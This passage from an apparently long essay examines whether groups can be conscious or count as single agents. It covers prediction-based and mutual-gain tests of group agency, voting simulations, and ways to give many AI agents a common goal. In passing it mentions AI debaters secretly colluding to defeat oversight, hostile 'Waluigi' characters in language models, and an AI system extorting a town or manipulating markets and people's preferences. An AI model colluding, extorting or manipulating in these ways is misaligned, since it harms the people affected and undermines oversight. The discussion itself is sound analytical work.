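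The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth connect feeling with the regulation of a living body. Schwitzgebel replies that the United States maintains homeostasis too, since farmers feed everyone else and doctors keep people healthy, and that an android might be conscious without being an organism. But a country's setpoints, unlike a body's, do not clearly serve its survival. A country's parts can also live without it, as Czechoslovakia's citizens did after the country ceased to exist at the end of 1992.

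| Theory | What a group would need | Where goals matter |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Members whose states depend strongly on each other | Nowhere directly |
| Global workspace | A central exchange open to all its parts | Members can have rival aims |
| Higher-order | Representations of its own mental states | It could represent its own divisions |
| Sufficiently complex agency | Beliefs, goals and actions of its own | The group's aims must be fairly consistent |
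| Brain biology | A living brain | Nowhere, since no ordinary group qualifies |
| Bodily regulation | A living body that keeps itself going | The whole needs setpoints, and shared stakes would help |

None of these theories requires members to want the same outcome. Shared aims may still help in practice, by getting people to communicate more.

### Do a group's interests count?

List and Pettit hold that group agents should be responsible for what they do but have fewer rights than people. A company should answer for an oil spill, for example, but it should have free speech only if that benefits individuals. The US Supreme Court took a different view in *Citizens United* (2010), ruling that some free-speech rights apply to corporations.

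List and Pettit also call group agents persons. In *Group Agents*, O'Madagain (2012) asks whether a group should count as a person if it is like a philosopher's zombie, a being that acts intelligently but feels nothing. The philosopher Briggs raised the opposite worry, that if people and companies are agents by the same definition, it is unclear why companies should have fewer rights. List now answers that only beings capable of experience matter morally for their own sake.

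Several arguments support giving a group's interests some weight of their own. One is that a group that can make a contract can apparently be wronged by someone who breaks it. Another starts from the theory that a person's life goes well if their desires come true, even if they never find out. If people can benefit from success they never feel, perhaps companies can too. A third argument is for caution, because the theories that rule out group experience might be wrong.

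The argument from contracts is weak, because a broken contract also harms employees, owners or customers, and their losses may explain everything that is wrong with breaking it. The argument from desires needs a limit on which goals count, because otherwise it would also apply to a thermostat, which has a goal too. Giving companies weight of their own would also let people multiply their influence by registering more companies. The argument from caution is better, but it justifies giving groups only a little weight if List is right that they are weakly integrated.

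Suppose all the members of a chess club want to close it and nobody else would be affected. If the club's aim of continuing mattered in its own right, there would be some reason to keep it open against everyone's wishes. That seems wrong for a club that feels nothing. If the club could suffer or enjoy its existence, the members would have to consider how closing it would affect the club as well as themselves.

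Denying that groups have experience may also make it harder to hold them responsible. Kramer describes the philosopher Baddorf's argument that only something with a mind can be accountable, and that having a mind requires consciousness. If so, an oil company that isn't conscious could not be accountable for its spill. List can reply that a company that understands the risks and can choose to avoid them is responsible whether or not it can feel guilty. A court can also order it to pay for the damage without settling the question.

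## Two mathematical tests of when many agents make one

Nobody knows how to observe whether a company feels anything, but we can observe how it behaves. Two teams of researchers have set feeling aside and devised mathematical tests of when several agents amount to one. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent if a simpler model, which treats it as a single goal-seeker, correctly predicts how it responds to changes. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) instead require that every member does better by its own standard once the members combine.

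### What counts as an agent in the prediction test

The prediction test builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions come to affect the world differently. Suppose an electrician miswires a house so that the heater blows cold air. Someone who wanted a warm room would soon turn it off, but an ordinary thermostat would keep it running as the room got colder. By this definition, then, the thermostat isn't an agent, even though it has a setpoint.

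To make the idea precise, both teams distinguish events from the rules that govern them. The temperature of the room is an event, and "switching on the heater warms the room" is a rule. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it changes when other rules change. Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent with a particular goal if its policy serves that goal as well as any policy could, whatever the other rules and policies are.

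Taken literally, this makes everything an agent. A boulder that stays where it is does as well as possible at a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally. Calling the boulder an agent can't lead to false predictions, because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the boulder, but a device that changed its behaviour aimlessly would still count, because it too fits a goal that all outcomes satisfy. A useful test also needs a goal that some behaviour would fail to serve.

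### A faithful simpler model

Suppose three partners in a bakery each decide how many loaves to bake. A detailed model contains all three decisions. A simpler model contains one agent, the bakery, which chooses the total to maximize profit. We translate the detailed model into the simpler one by adding the three numbers.

Now the price of flour doubles. We can use the detailed model to work out what each partner will bake and add up the loaves, or we can put the new price into the simpler model and work out the most profitable total. The simpler model is faithful if both methods give the same answer for every change the models cover. The stricter version of the definition also requires every change we can describe in the simpler model to correspond to one we could make in the detailed model.

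If the partners share the profits and plan together, the simpler model may well be faithful. If each keeps the money from their own loaves, they will probably bake more than a single owner would, because each ignores how their extra loaves lower the price the others get. A model of the bakery as one agent seeking joint profit would then predict too few loaves. A model with a different goal might still fit, so this failure wouldn't prove that the bakery isn't an agent.

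Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes its policy and the simpler model keeps every detail that the group's decision depends on. A thousand ordinary thermostats, for example, would not form an agent. The researchers hope that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, because debaters that secretly worked together could defeat its purpose. This theorem isn't enough on its own, because debaters that learn to win change their policies.

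### Why shared aims are not enough

Two agents can want exactly the same thing and still fail the prediction test. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together but can't contact each other. Both score 2 if they meet at the lake, 1 if they meet at the café and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the café, neither can do better by going to the lake alone, so they may both end up at the café. A single agent controlling both friends would always choose the lake, so a one-agent model wrongly rules out their meeting at the café.

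Jørgensen and colleagues give the mathematical version of this case and show that the result depends on how the agents reason. If each friend assumes the other will adapt to their choice, both go to the lake and the pair passes.

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* makes the opposite mistake. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal, so it counts a person and a helpful robot as one agent, even when only the person knows what they want and the robot has to work it out by watching. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the error and hope to correct it.

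### The actor and the critic

The prediction test was partly a response to a puzzle about actor-critic systems, in which a critic rates possible actions and an actor takes the highest-rated one. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned a standard way of analysing what such systems have an incentive to do. When the analysis treats only the critic as an agent, it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, although in practice it clearly is.

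Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents, one seeking high ratings and the other accurate ones. They added that a coarser diagram, with a single agent seeking the reward, would also be accurate, but they didn't explain why.

A small example makes the explanation easier to follow. A robot can turn left or right, and it earns a reward if it finds a ball. Turning right takes it to the garden 90 per cent of the time, and turning left does so only 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise it ends up in the cellar. There is a ball in the garden with probability 0.6 and in the cellar with probability 0.1. The chance of a reward is therefore:

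- turning left: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20
- turning right: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

An accurate critic rates turning left 0.20 and turning right 0.55, so the actor turns right. If somebody swaps the two probabilities of finding a ball, the ratings become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor turns left. A single agent that wanted the ball would also turn right in the first case and left in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any such probabilities in a system that chooses once between two actions. The one-agent model is therefore faithful, although neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its goal.

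The critic doesn't appear in the one-agent model, so the proof covers changes to the surroundings and the rewards but not changes to the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always rated turning left higher, the actor would turn left wherever the ball was, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong action. So whether the pair counts as one agent depends on which changes one wants to predict.

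### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also used the test to compare voting rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, ranging from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by the total pollution of all five countries. The strength of these effects varies randomly from person to person, so citizens of the same country want different levels of pollution.

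The researchers then reduced citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might do. In the detailed model, the new pollution levels depend on all 1,000 citizens. In the simpler model there are just five agents, and each country acts to make the following quantity as large as possible:

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*<sup>2</sup> − *DQ*<sup>2</sup>

Here *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *A*, *B* and *D* are numbers that describe the country's goal. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes to predict the countries' new goals from their citizens' new tastes. The researchers tested it on 500 further sets.

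They compared three voting rules. Under median voting, each country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the random-dictator rule, it picks a citizen at random and adopts the level that person wants.

Under the third rule, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report how much each level is worth to them, and the country chooses the level with the highest total. Payments then remove any gain from lying. Suppose three flatmates are choosing between a party and a quiet evening. The party is worth €30 to Hana, while quiet is worth €10 and €15 to the other two. The party wins by 30 to 25, but Hana pays €25, the value the others lose by missing their quiet evening. If the party were worth only €20 to her, she could still win by claiming €30, but she would pay €25 for something worth €20.

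| Voting rule | Improvement on the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are average errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. For the first two rules, the baseline prediction is always the pollution levels from before the citizens' tastes changed. For the random dictator, it is the average of those levels over many draws.

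The 95.0 per cent figure is mainly a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' scores has exactly the same form as the country's goal, so the researchers knew in advance that a perfect one-agent model of each country existed. The remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting is the more informative case because the formula was not guaranteed to fit.

The random dictator does poorly on the prediction test because nobody can tell from the citizens' tastes who will be chosen by lot. Once someone is chosen, the country behaves exactly like one agent with that citizen's goal, so a country with a known, permanent dictator would pass the test perfectly. Moen, by contrast, denies that a group under a dictator is an agent, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's. He excludes groups that always follow a majority for the same reason. The prediction test doesn't require a group's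 goals to be separate from those of its members, so passing it can't settle whether the group is an agent in its own right.

### What the simulation assumes

Moen objected that group agents become unpredictable when members misreport their views. The simulation largely avoids this problem. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the payments make honest reporting each country's best strategy. Median voting also gives little reason to lie, because someone who wants less pollution than the median can't lower it by asking for even less. Each country also answers only one question, so it never faces the linked questions that give Moen's voters a reason to lie.

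The simulation does show that a group can be predictable even when its members disagree, depending on the decision rule. The same kinds of citizens produced predictable countries under two rules and unpredictable ones under the third. To test Moen's objection directly, researchers could have the citizens vote on several linked questions, such as whether pollution is harmful and whether cutting it is affordable, and let them lie whenever it served their goals.

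The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the changes. Moen, following Dennett, holds that treating something as an agent is justified only if no other approach predicts as well. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, another approach does predict as well, because the simulation's equations imply that pollution depends linearly on the average change of taste in each of the five countries. Someone could therefore predict pollution exactly by multiplying each average by a fixed number and adding the results, without mentioning goals.

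The model also has an advantage because the countries' goals may change whenever the citizens' tastes do. For any five pollution levels, some set of goals would produce exactly those levels. A country that set its pollution by an absurd but fixed formula could therefore do well too, as long as the network could learn the formula. A harder test would keep the citizens' tastes fixed, force one country to cut its pollution, and check whether the other four respond as their existing goals imply. The researchers used the countries' responses to one another to estimate part of each goal, but the figures in the table don't separately measure how well the model predicts those responses.

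Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. The simulated citizens' tastes come from narrow ranges, and every country faces the same kind of trade-off. Countries with deeper divisions might be harder to model as agents, even under median voting.

### Combining agents by multiplication

Lee and colleagues instead represent an agent as a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they prefer and act to bring them about. In their example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself pet one. They mainly ask whether a neural network can contain several subagents, but the mathematics would apply equally to people or firms that fit this description.

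To combine agents, they take a weighted geometric average of the probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*)<sup>β₁</sup> × *P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)<sup>β₂</sup> × … × *P*<sub>n</sub>(*o*)<sup>βₙ</sup> ÷ *Z*

Here *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is the probability the first agent gives to outcome *o*, and *P*(*o*) is the probability the combined agent gives to it. The weights β add to 1 and determine how much influence each agent has. Dividing by *Z* makes the combined probabilities add to 1. The formula is equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, if an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Because the formula multiplies the agents' probabilities together, an agent that gives an outcome almost no probability can nearly veto it.

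The same logarithm serves as each agent's score. Lee and colleagues chose it because training pushes a language model to give high log probabilities to the text it learns from. An agent gains by joining if its average score is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own:

gain = Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*<sub>i</sub>(*o*) − Σ *P*<sub>i</sub>(*o*) log *P*<sub>i</sub>(*o*)

Suppose Fay and Gus have to choose between dinner, the opera and a football match. Both lean towards dinner. Fay's second choice is the opera and Gus's is the football, and each almost rules out the other's second choice. Their preferences get equal weight.

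| | Dinner | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay alone | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Gus alone | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Geometric average | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Plain average | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The geometric average of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7, but that of 0.299 and 0.001 is only about 0.017. Dividing by the total, about 0.735, gives the combined probabilities in the table. For Fay, dinner scores −0.357, the opera −1.207 and the football −6.908, using natural logarithms. Alone, her average score is:

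0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.299 × (−1.207) + 0.001 × (−6.908) = −0.618

Under the combined probabilities it rises to −0.531, and Gus's score rises by the same amount. Each loses most of the chance of a second choice, but both gain because dinner becomes much more likely.

The plain average has the opposite effect. It leaves dinner at 0.7 but puts the football match, which Fay had almost ruled out, at 0.15, so her score drops to −1.467. Lee and colleagues prove that no plain average can make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging spreads the probabilities more widely, so the members' gains and losses, weighted by their influence, add up to a net loss unless the members are identical.

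### Why two outcomes are too few

Two agents who face only two outcomes cannot both gain by combining. Suppose one agent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. An agent that combines them with equal weights gives it 0.786. The second agent's score rises from −0.673 to −0.598 because the combined agent favours the first outcome more strongly than the second agent does. The first agent's score falls from −0.325 to −0.575 because the combined agent favours that outcome less strongly than the first agent does.

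With two outcomes, the combined probability always lies between the two original ones, whatever the weights. If both agents favour the same outcome, the more moderate agent gains and the more extreme one loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, combine to 0.663 with equal weights, which is too low for the first agent and too high for the second.

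With three or more outcomes, agents can agree about one outcome while disagreeing about the rest. Lee and colleagues prove that any number of agents can then all gain, using the same pattern as in the case of Fay and Gus. Every agent strongly favours a common default, gives some probability to an alternative of its own, and almost rules out everyone else's alternative. Multiplying the agents' probabilities therefore suppresses the alternatives and leaves the default.

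Lee and colleagues prove that even with three outcomes, some sets of agents can't all gain from combining, whatever their weights. No agent gains by joining one that gives every outcome the same probability, since this only dilutes its own preferences. Identical agents gain nothing either, because combining them produces the same agent again. Splitting an agent into near-copies doesn't make all the copies better off. The agents that pass the test share a leading aim but differ considerably in their other aims.

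### Subagents inside subagents

Lee and colleagues want their theory to work at every scale, so that a combined agent can itself combine with others. Part of the theory does, because the larger group's probabilities don't change when an agent is replaced by subagents that combine to give the same probabilities.

The gains carry over less reliably, because an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For instance, someone might do well by joining a hard-working team although the part of them that wants to sleep does worse. If cells form people and people form firms, mutual gain among the people in a firm doesn't show whether everything inside each person gains too.

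Another theorem shows why it is risky to infer an agent's subagents from its behaviour. If an agent gives every outcome some probability, one can split it into any number of different subagents whose probabilities multiply back to the original's. Finding such a set is therefore no evidence that the agent really has those parts. To find the real parts of a neural network or a committee, one would have to look inside it.

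Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. In the theory, if someone gives more weight to a benevolent subagent while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, either an opposed subagent must gain weight or an allied one must lose it. This follows almost directly from the assumption that behaviour barely changes, but people usually train a model to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such characters in any particular model.

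### Is a higher score a reason to join?

As a measure of how well an agent is doing, the log score oddly counts a wish for variety as a weak preference for the more probable option. Suppose someone wants fish for dinner seven nights out of ten and meat on the other three. Fish is the more probable meal, so it has the higher score, and a diet of only fish would have the highest average score.

This also affects the case of Fay and Gus, because Fay could raise her score without him by becoming more decisive. If she squared her probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, dinner would have a probability of 0.846 and the opera 0.154, with almost nothing left for the football. Her average score would be −0.488, better than the −0.531 she gets by combining with Gus. So by her own standard, combining is better than staying as she is but worse than something she could do alone. To show that she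 had a reason to join, one would have to compare the combination with her best alternative.

The result also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If the choice is between dinner and "a show", which covers both the opera and the football, Fay and Gus both have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so they are identical and neither gains from combining. The prediction test has a similar weakness. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether something in a model counts as a decision or a goal depends on what else the model includes. For example, if one leaves out the reward but keeps the thing that produces it, that thing appears to be the goal.

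### How the two tests differ

The prediction test checks whether the whole behaves as one agent, while the mutual-gain test checks whether its parts have reason to stay. A country under a permanent dictator passes the prediction test however miserable its people are, but it would fail the mutual-gain test if the dictator pursued outcomes that some of the people had almost ruled out. The mutual-gain test can therefore detect some coercion that Queller and Strassmann's measure of visible conflict would miss.

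Conversely, Fay and Gus pass the mutual-gain test even if they have never met, because the formula describes what they would be like if they combined, whether or not they do. The prediction test concerns how a group responds to change, so two strangers who each follow their own plans would not pass it just because they could benefit from planning together.

Neither test requires members to have the same aims. The prediction test makes the idea of goal-directed group behaviour precise. The mutual-gain test is closer to shared stakes but less demanding, because members need only do better together than they did apart. They can gain very different amounts and still compete over how much weight each has.

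Choosing a dictator by lot fails both tests, but for different reasons. In the pollution simulation, an observer couldn't predict a country's behaviour without knowing who had won the draw. For Lee and colleagues, taking a plain average of probabilities is the same as letting a randomly chosen member decide. It fails because members lose too much when the person chosen has preferences opposed to theirs.

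Both tests also leave out how a group changes over time. Jørgensen and colleagues model groups that have settled into an equilibrium, though they note that learning agents may instead cycle, each changing its policy in response to the others. Lee and colleagues analyse a single step, such as a language model's choice of its next word. A member that passes the mutual-gain test at one step may lose at the next and then have reason to leave.

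## Whether a common goal could be specified for many AI agents

Both tests take the members' goals as given. Engineers who build a system of many AI agents can also choose those goals, so agreement should be easier to arrange than in a colony or a state, and sometimes it is. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents all had the same task, a computer could check the proof, and nothing in the task put them in conflict.

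A goal is harder to specify for agents that manage a city's traffic or work for several firms at once. People disagree about what such agents should achieve, and no program can check whether the agents have achieved it. A developer could try four approaches.

| | What somebody must write down | Who chooses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward for all | A score for the results of the whole system | The developer | The score leaves something out, or agents can't tell what they contributed |
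| A weighted sum of utilities | Each party's utility for every outcome, and each party's weight | The parties state their utilities, but somebody has to settle the weights | Parties exaggerate, or hold different beliefs |
| A shared setpoint | A target, a way to measure it, and a signal that gives every agent the error | Whoever sets the target | Agents overcorrect, ignore the signal or manipulate it |
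| A decision procedure | Rules for making proposals and reaching agreement | Whoever writes the rules | The agents don't agree, or agree on something bad |

### The same reward for every agent

Giving agents the same instruction doesn't always give them the same goal. Suppose a company tells 1,000 sales agents, "Sell as many phones as you can." The agents then have 1,000 different goals, because each is trying to increase its own sales, and two of them can compete for the same customer. If the company instead scores every agent on the group's total sales, they have one goal and gain or lose together.

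But the total is a very poor measure of what any one agent did. Suppose the team sells about 50,000 phones a month, and the figure varies by 2,000 for reasons unrelated to the agents. An agent that doubles its sales from 50 to 100 can't see the effect in the total. The problem can arise even with two agents. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by giving each negotiation a single score, which they acknowledge makes it hard to tell which remarks helped. They suggest scoring each turn separately, or dividing the score according to what each turn contributed.

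A mistake in a shared reward also affects every agent on the team. If the score counts sales but not returns, no agent has a reason to object when the others mislead customers. Agents that all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it, like the two friends who end up at the café because each expects the other to be there.

### A weighted sum of different utilities

A system may have to serve parties who want different things. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, on four assumptions, there is only one way to combine their preferences:

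- Each party's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory. The party ranks all gambles without cycles, a tiny change in probability doesn't reverse a clear preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better.
- The group's preferences between gambles follow the same theory.
- If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If at least one party prefers the first and none prefers the second, the group prefers the first.
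- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The group must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, in which each *w* is a positive weight:

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>

This avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because utilities contain more information than rankings. They also reflect what risks a person would take to get one option rather than another.

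Suppose a florist and a furniture shop share a fleet of delivery robots. The florist wants speed and the shop wants low costs.

| | Fast | Cheap | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florist's utility | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Furniture shop's utility | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum with equal weights | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum with a weight of 0.8 for the florist | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The 7 means that each business finds the middle option as good as a 70 per cent chance of its favourite and a 30 per cent chance of its least favourite. The robots choose the middle option if the weights are equal, but they choose speed once the florist's weight passes 0.7. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

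Even equal weights have no meaning until somebody decides how to compare one party's gains with another's. If we multiply all the furniture shop's utilities by three, they still describe the same preferences, but the sums with equal weights become 5, 15 and 14, and the cheap option wins.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. If two people equally need the only dose of a medicine, a group may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them outright. But the two options score the same in a sum with equal weights.

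### When the parties also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth assumption often fails, since parties with different aims tend to have different beliefs too. Critch and Russell showed in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that when beliefs differ, a system with fixed weights can miss arrangements that every party would prefer.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

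A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because it would treat a red cake and a green one alike. Critch and Russell proved that the weights have to change as the robot learns more. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Under any such policy, a party's current weight is proportional to:

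starting weight × the probability that the party gave to what the robot has observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1.

| The robot's choice | Sum with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
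|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The robot acts like a single agent that is unsure whether it is in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and only her wishes count, or one where Bob's beliefs are true and only his count. So a single coherent agent can act for two parties who disagree about both aims and facts.

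Over time, however, a small difference in accuracy can decide whom the agent serves. Suppose that each day one party assigns a probability of 0.6 to what then happens, and the other assigns it 0.5. If they start with equal weights, the first party's weight is 0.86 after ten days and 0.97 after twenty. By then, the other party might well want to withdraw. Critch and Russell acknowledge this risk, and their model leaves out anything the parties do to influence the agent once it is running. They also assume that each party knows what the other believes and is no longer persuaded by it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

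Another objection is that Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the colour, one will get 30 and the other nothing, for a total of 30, whereas halving the cake gives them 40 between them. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because it rests on two disagreements that cancel out.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that it can arise even among people with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. They imagine two politicians considering a reform. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other state these values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The first politician expects to gain from the reform if the probability is 0.8, since 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and the second expects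 to gain the same amount if it is 0.2. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, although the reform loses 40 in total in either state. Kurata and Nakamura propose that a group should respect unanimity only where its members agree about how good the outcomes are. Under that rule, the robot could ignore the bet and halve the cake.

Which rule is better depends on its purpose. The bet makes a shared system more attractive to join, which Critch wanted so that countries would share powerful AI systems instead of racing to build their own. Halving the cake is better for someone who cares about how the parties fare.

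### A shared setpoint

A developer could instead choose a target value and send every agent a signal showing how far the system is from it. Suppose 100 agents run on a computing cluster that is using 50 kilowatts more than its target. If every agent responds by cutting its own use by 1 kilowatt, the cluster ends up 50 kilowatts below the target. The developer therefore also has to specify how strongly each agent should respond.

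Lyons and colleagues base a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, on this kind of regulation. They start with a puzzle about externalities. Suppose a woman's loud parties are worth $10 to her and cost the man next door $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, he will pay her about $15 to stop. If the parties are worth $20 to her and cost him $10, he will put up with them. An economist can describe either result as his choice, which seems to leave no room for externalities.

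Lyons and colleagues define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone, so the agent can't regulate it. They treat misalignment between people and AI systems as harm of this kind, and propose connecting the two through signals such as prices. They regard this as an engineering problem rather than the philosophical problem of finding the right values.

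Lyons and colleagues imagine a technology they call an "alignment compiler", modelled on a proposed market for guiding a central bank. Suppose the bank wants nominal gross domestic product, the money value of everything the economy produces, to grow by 5 per cent a year. Traders buy contracts if they expect faster growth and sell them if they expect slower growth. The bank tightens its policy a little with each purchase and loosens it with each sale. Trading settles when traders expect growth of 5 per cent. Lyons and colleagues suggest using similar markets to discover what AI systems would need from people to behave as people want.

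This might be a good way to reach a setpoint, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. The 5 per cent is given in advance, and the same market could have a target of 2 or 15 per cent instead.

The definition of misalignment doesn't supply a common goal, because it depends on which goals people already have. If the man next door stopped caring about sleep, the noise would no longer be an externality, so an AI system could remove the harm by changing what he wants. The definition also has trouble with extortion. If an AI system threatened to cut off a town's water and the town could pay it to stop, the town could regulate the threat, so the threat apparently wouldn't count as misalignment. Lyons and colleagues add that externalities affect both sides, since stopping the parties would harm the woman. They would change whichever side can be changed with less harm, but comparing the two harms raises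 the same difficulty as choosing Harsanyi's weights.

They also argue that markets lead traders to reveal what they believe. This fails when a trader cares more about the bank's policy than about the contract. A trader that would gain €10 million from a looser policy might be willing to lose €1 million selling contracts to bring it about, and a rich AI system could do the same.

### A procedure with no goal fixed in advance

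A developer could also leave the goal open and specify how the agents should decide what to do. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes this for populations of AI research agents. Its first principle is to give agents "a purpose, not a goal", because a capable agent tends to achieve a stated goal at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out. Nobody tells the lead researchers what to work on, but institutions decide which of their proposals receive resources. The institutions need criteria for choosing, so much of the goal moves from the agents' instructions into the funding rules.

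Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained a model to reach decisions by negotiation. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of opposed roles, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. In each negotiation, the model played one role and a frozen copy of it played the other. After each round, a second language model judged whether they had agreed on a definite plan. If they had, it scored a summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which means roughly everyone's growing ability to act. Negotiations that ended without agreement after seven rounds scored zero.

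During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to about 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A third model then compared solutions to 100 new conflicts. Excluding comparisons where the order of the answers changed the result, it rated the trained model's solution above the original model's in 57 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the method used to select the models' words. A version trained to promote collective agency without negotiating was rated above the original in only 40 to 42 per cent. Practice at negotiating therefore seems to have helped, though the researchers note that quick agreement may be premature compromise and that they tested only two parties at a time.

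The experiment shows less about how to reconcile conflicting goals. Both agents had instructions to increase collective agency as well as to play their roles, so they shared a goal from the start. The score also didn't depend on how well each role did. An agent could therefore abandon everything its role stood for without lowering its score, but it would score nothing if the two failed to agree.

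*Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) had earlier defined this common goal as the "infinite expansion" of agency. It has four aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality (the ability to renew, grow and endure). A model learned from scoring its own answers, giving each a single score because the researchers regard the four aspects as inseparable. When another language model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, 87.2 per cent of its consistent verdicts favoured the trained model's.

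The model had evidently learned to write answers that another model associates with the definition. But the definition leaves open the questions people are most likely to dispute. It doesn't specify how to weigh benevolence against power, and a single score hides whatever trade-off the model makes. It also doesn't specify whose agency should grow when one group's gain is another's loss, as when a dam gives a city electricity but floods a village. The researchers left the goal open-ended because they worry that a fixed one would let a single set of values dominate, but in practice the scoring model has to interpret whatever the definition leaves open.

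### A logic of helping

Writing down a goal doesn't ensure that a group achieves it together. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, proposes a formal account of when a group does so. He writes *E*<sub>i</sub>φ for "agent *i* brings about φ" and *A*<sub>i</sub>φ for "agent *i* tries to bring about φ". Agent *i* successfully helps agent *j* to achieve φ when:

*E*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>j</sub>φ → φ) ∧ *A*<sub>j</sub>φ

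Agent *i* helps agent *j* when *j* tries to bring about φ and *i* makes sure that φ happens if *j* tries. The designer of a system lists which patterns of help would make a group cohesive, and every member must give or receive some help. The group brings about φ if its members give all the help in at least one of these patterns.

When three people lift a piano, each helps the other two. In *Peanuts*, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick but usually pulls it away at the last moment. He tries to kick it, but she doesn't make sure that his attempt succeeds, so the pair doesn't bring about the kick. An AI agent that approves a colleague's report without reading it fails its team in a similar way.

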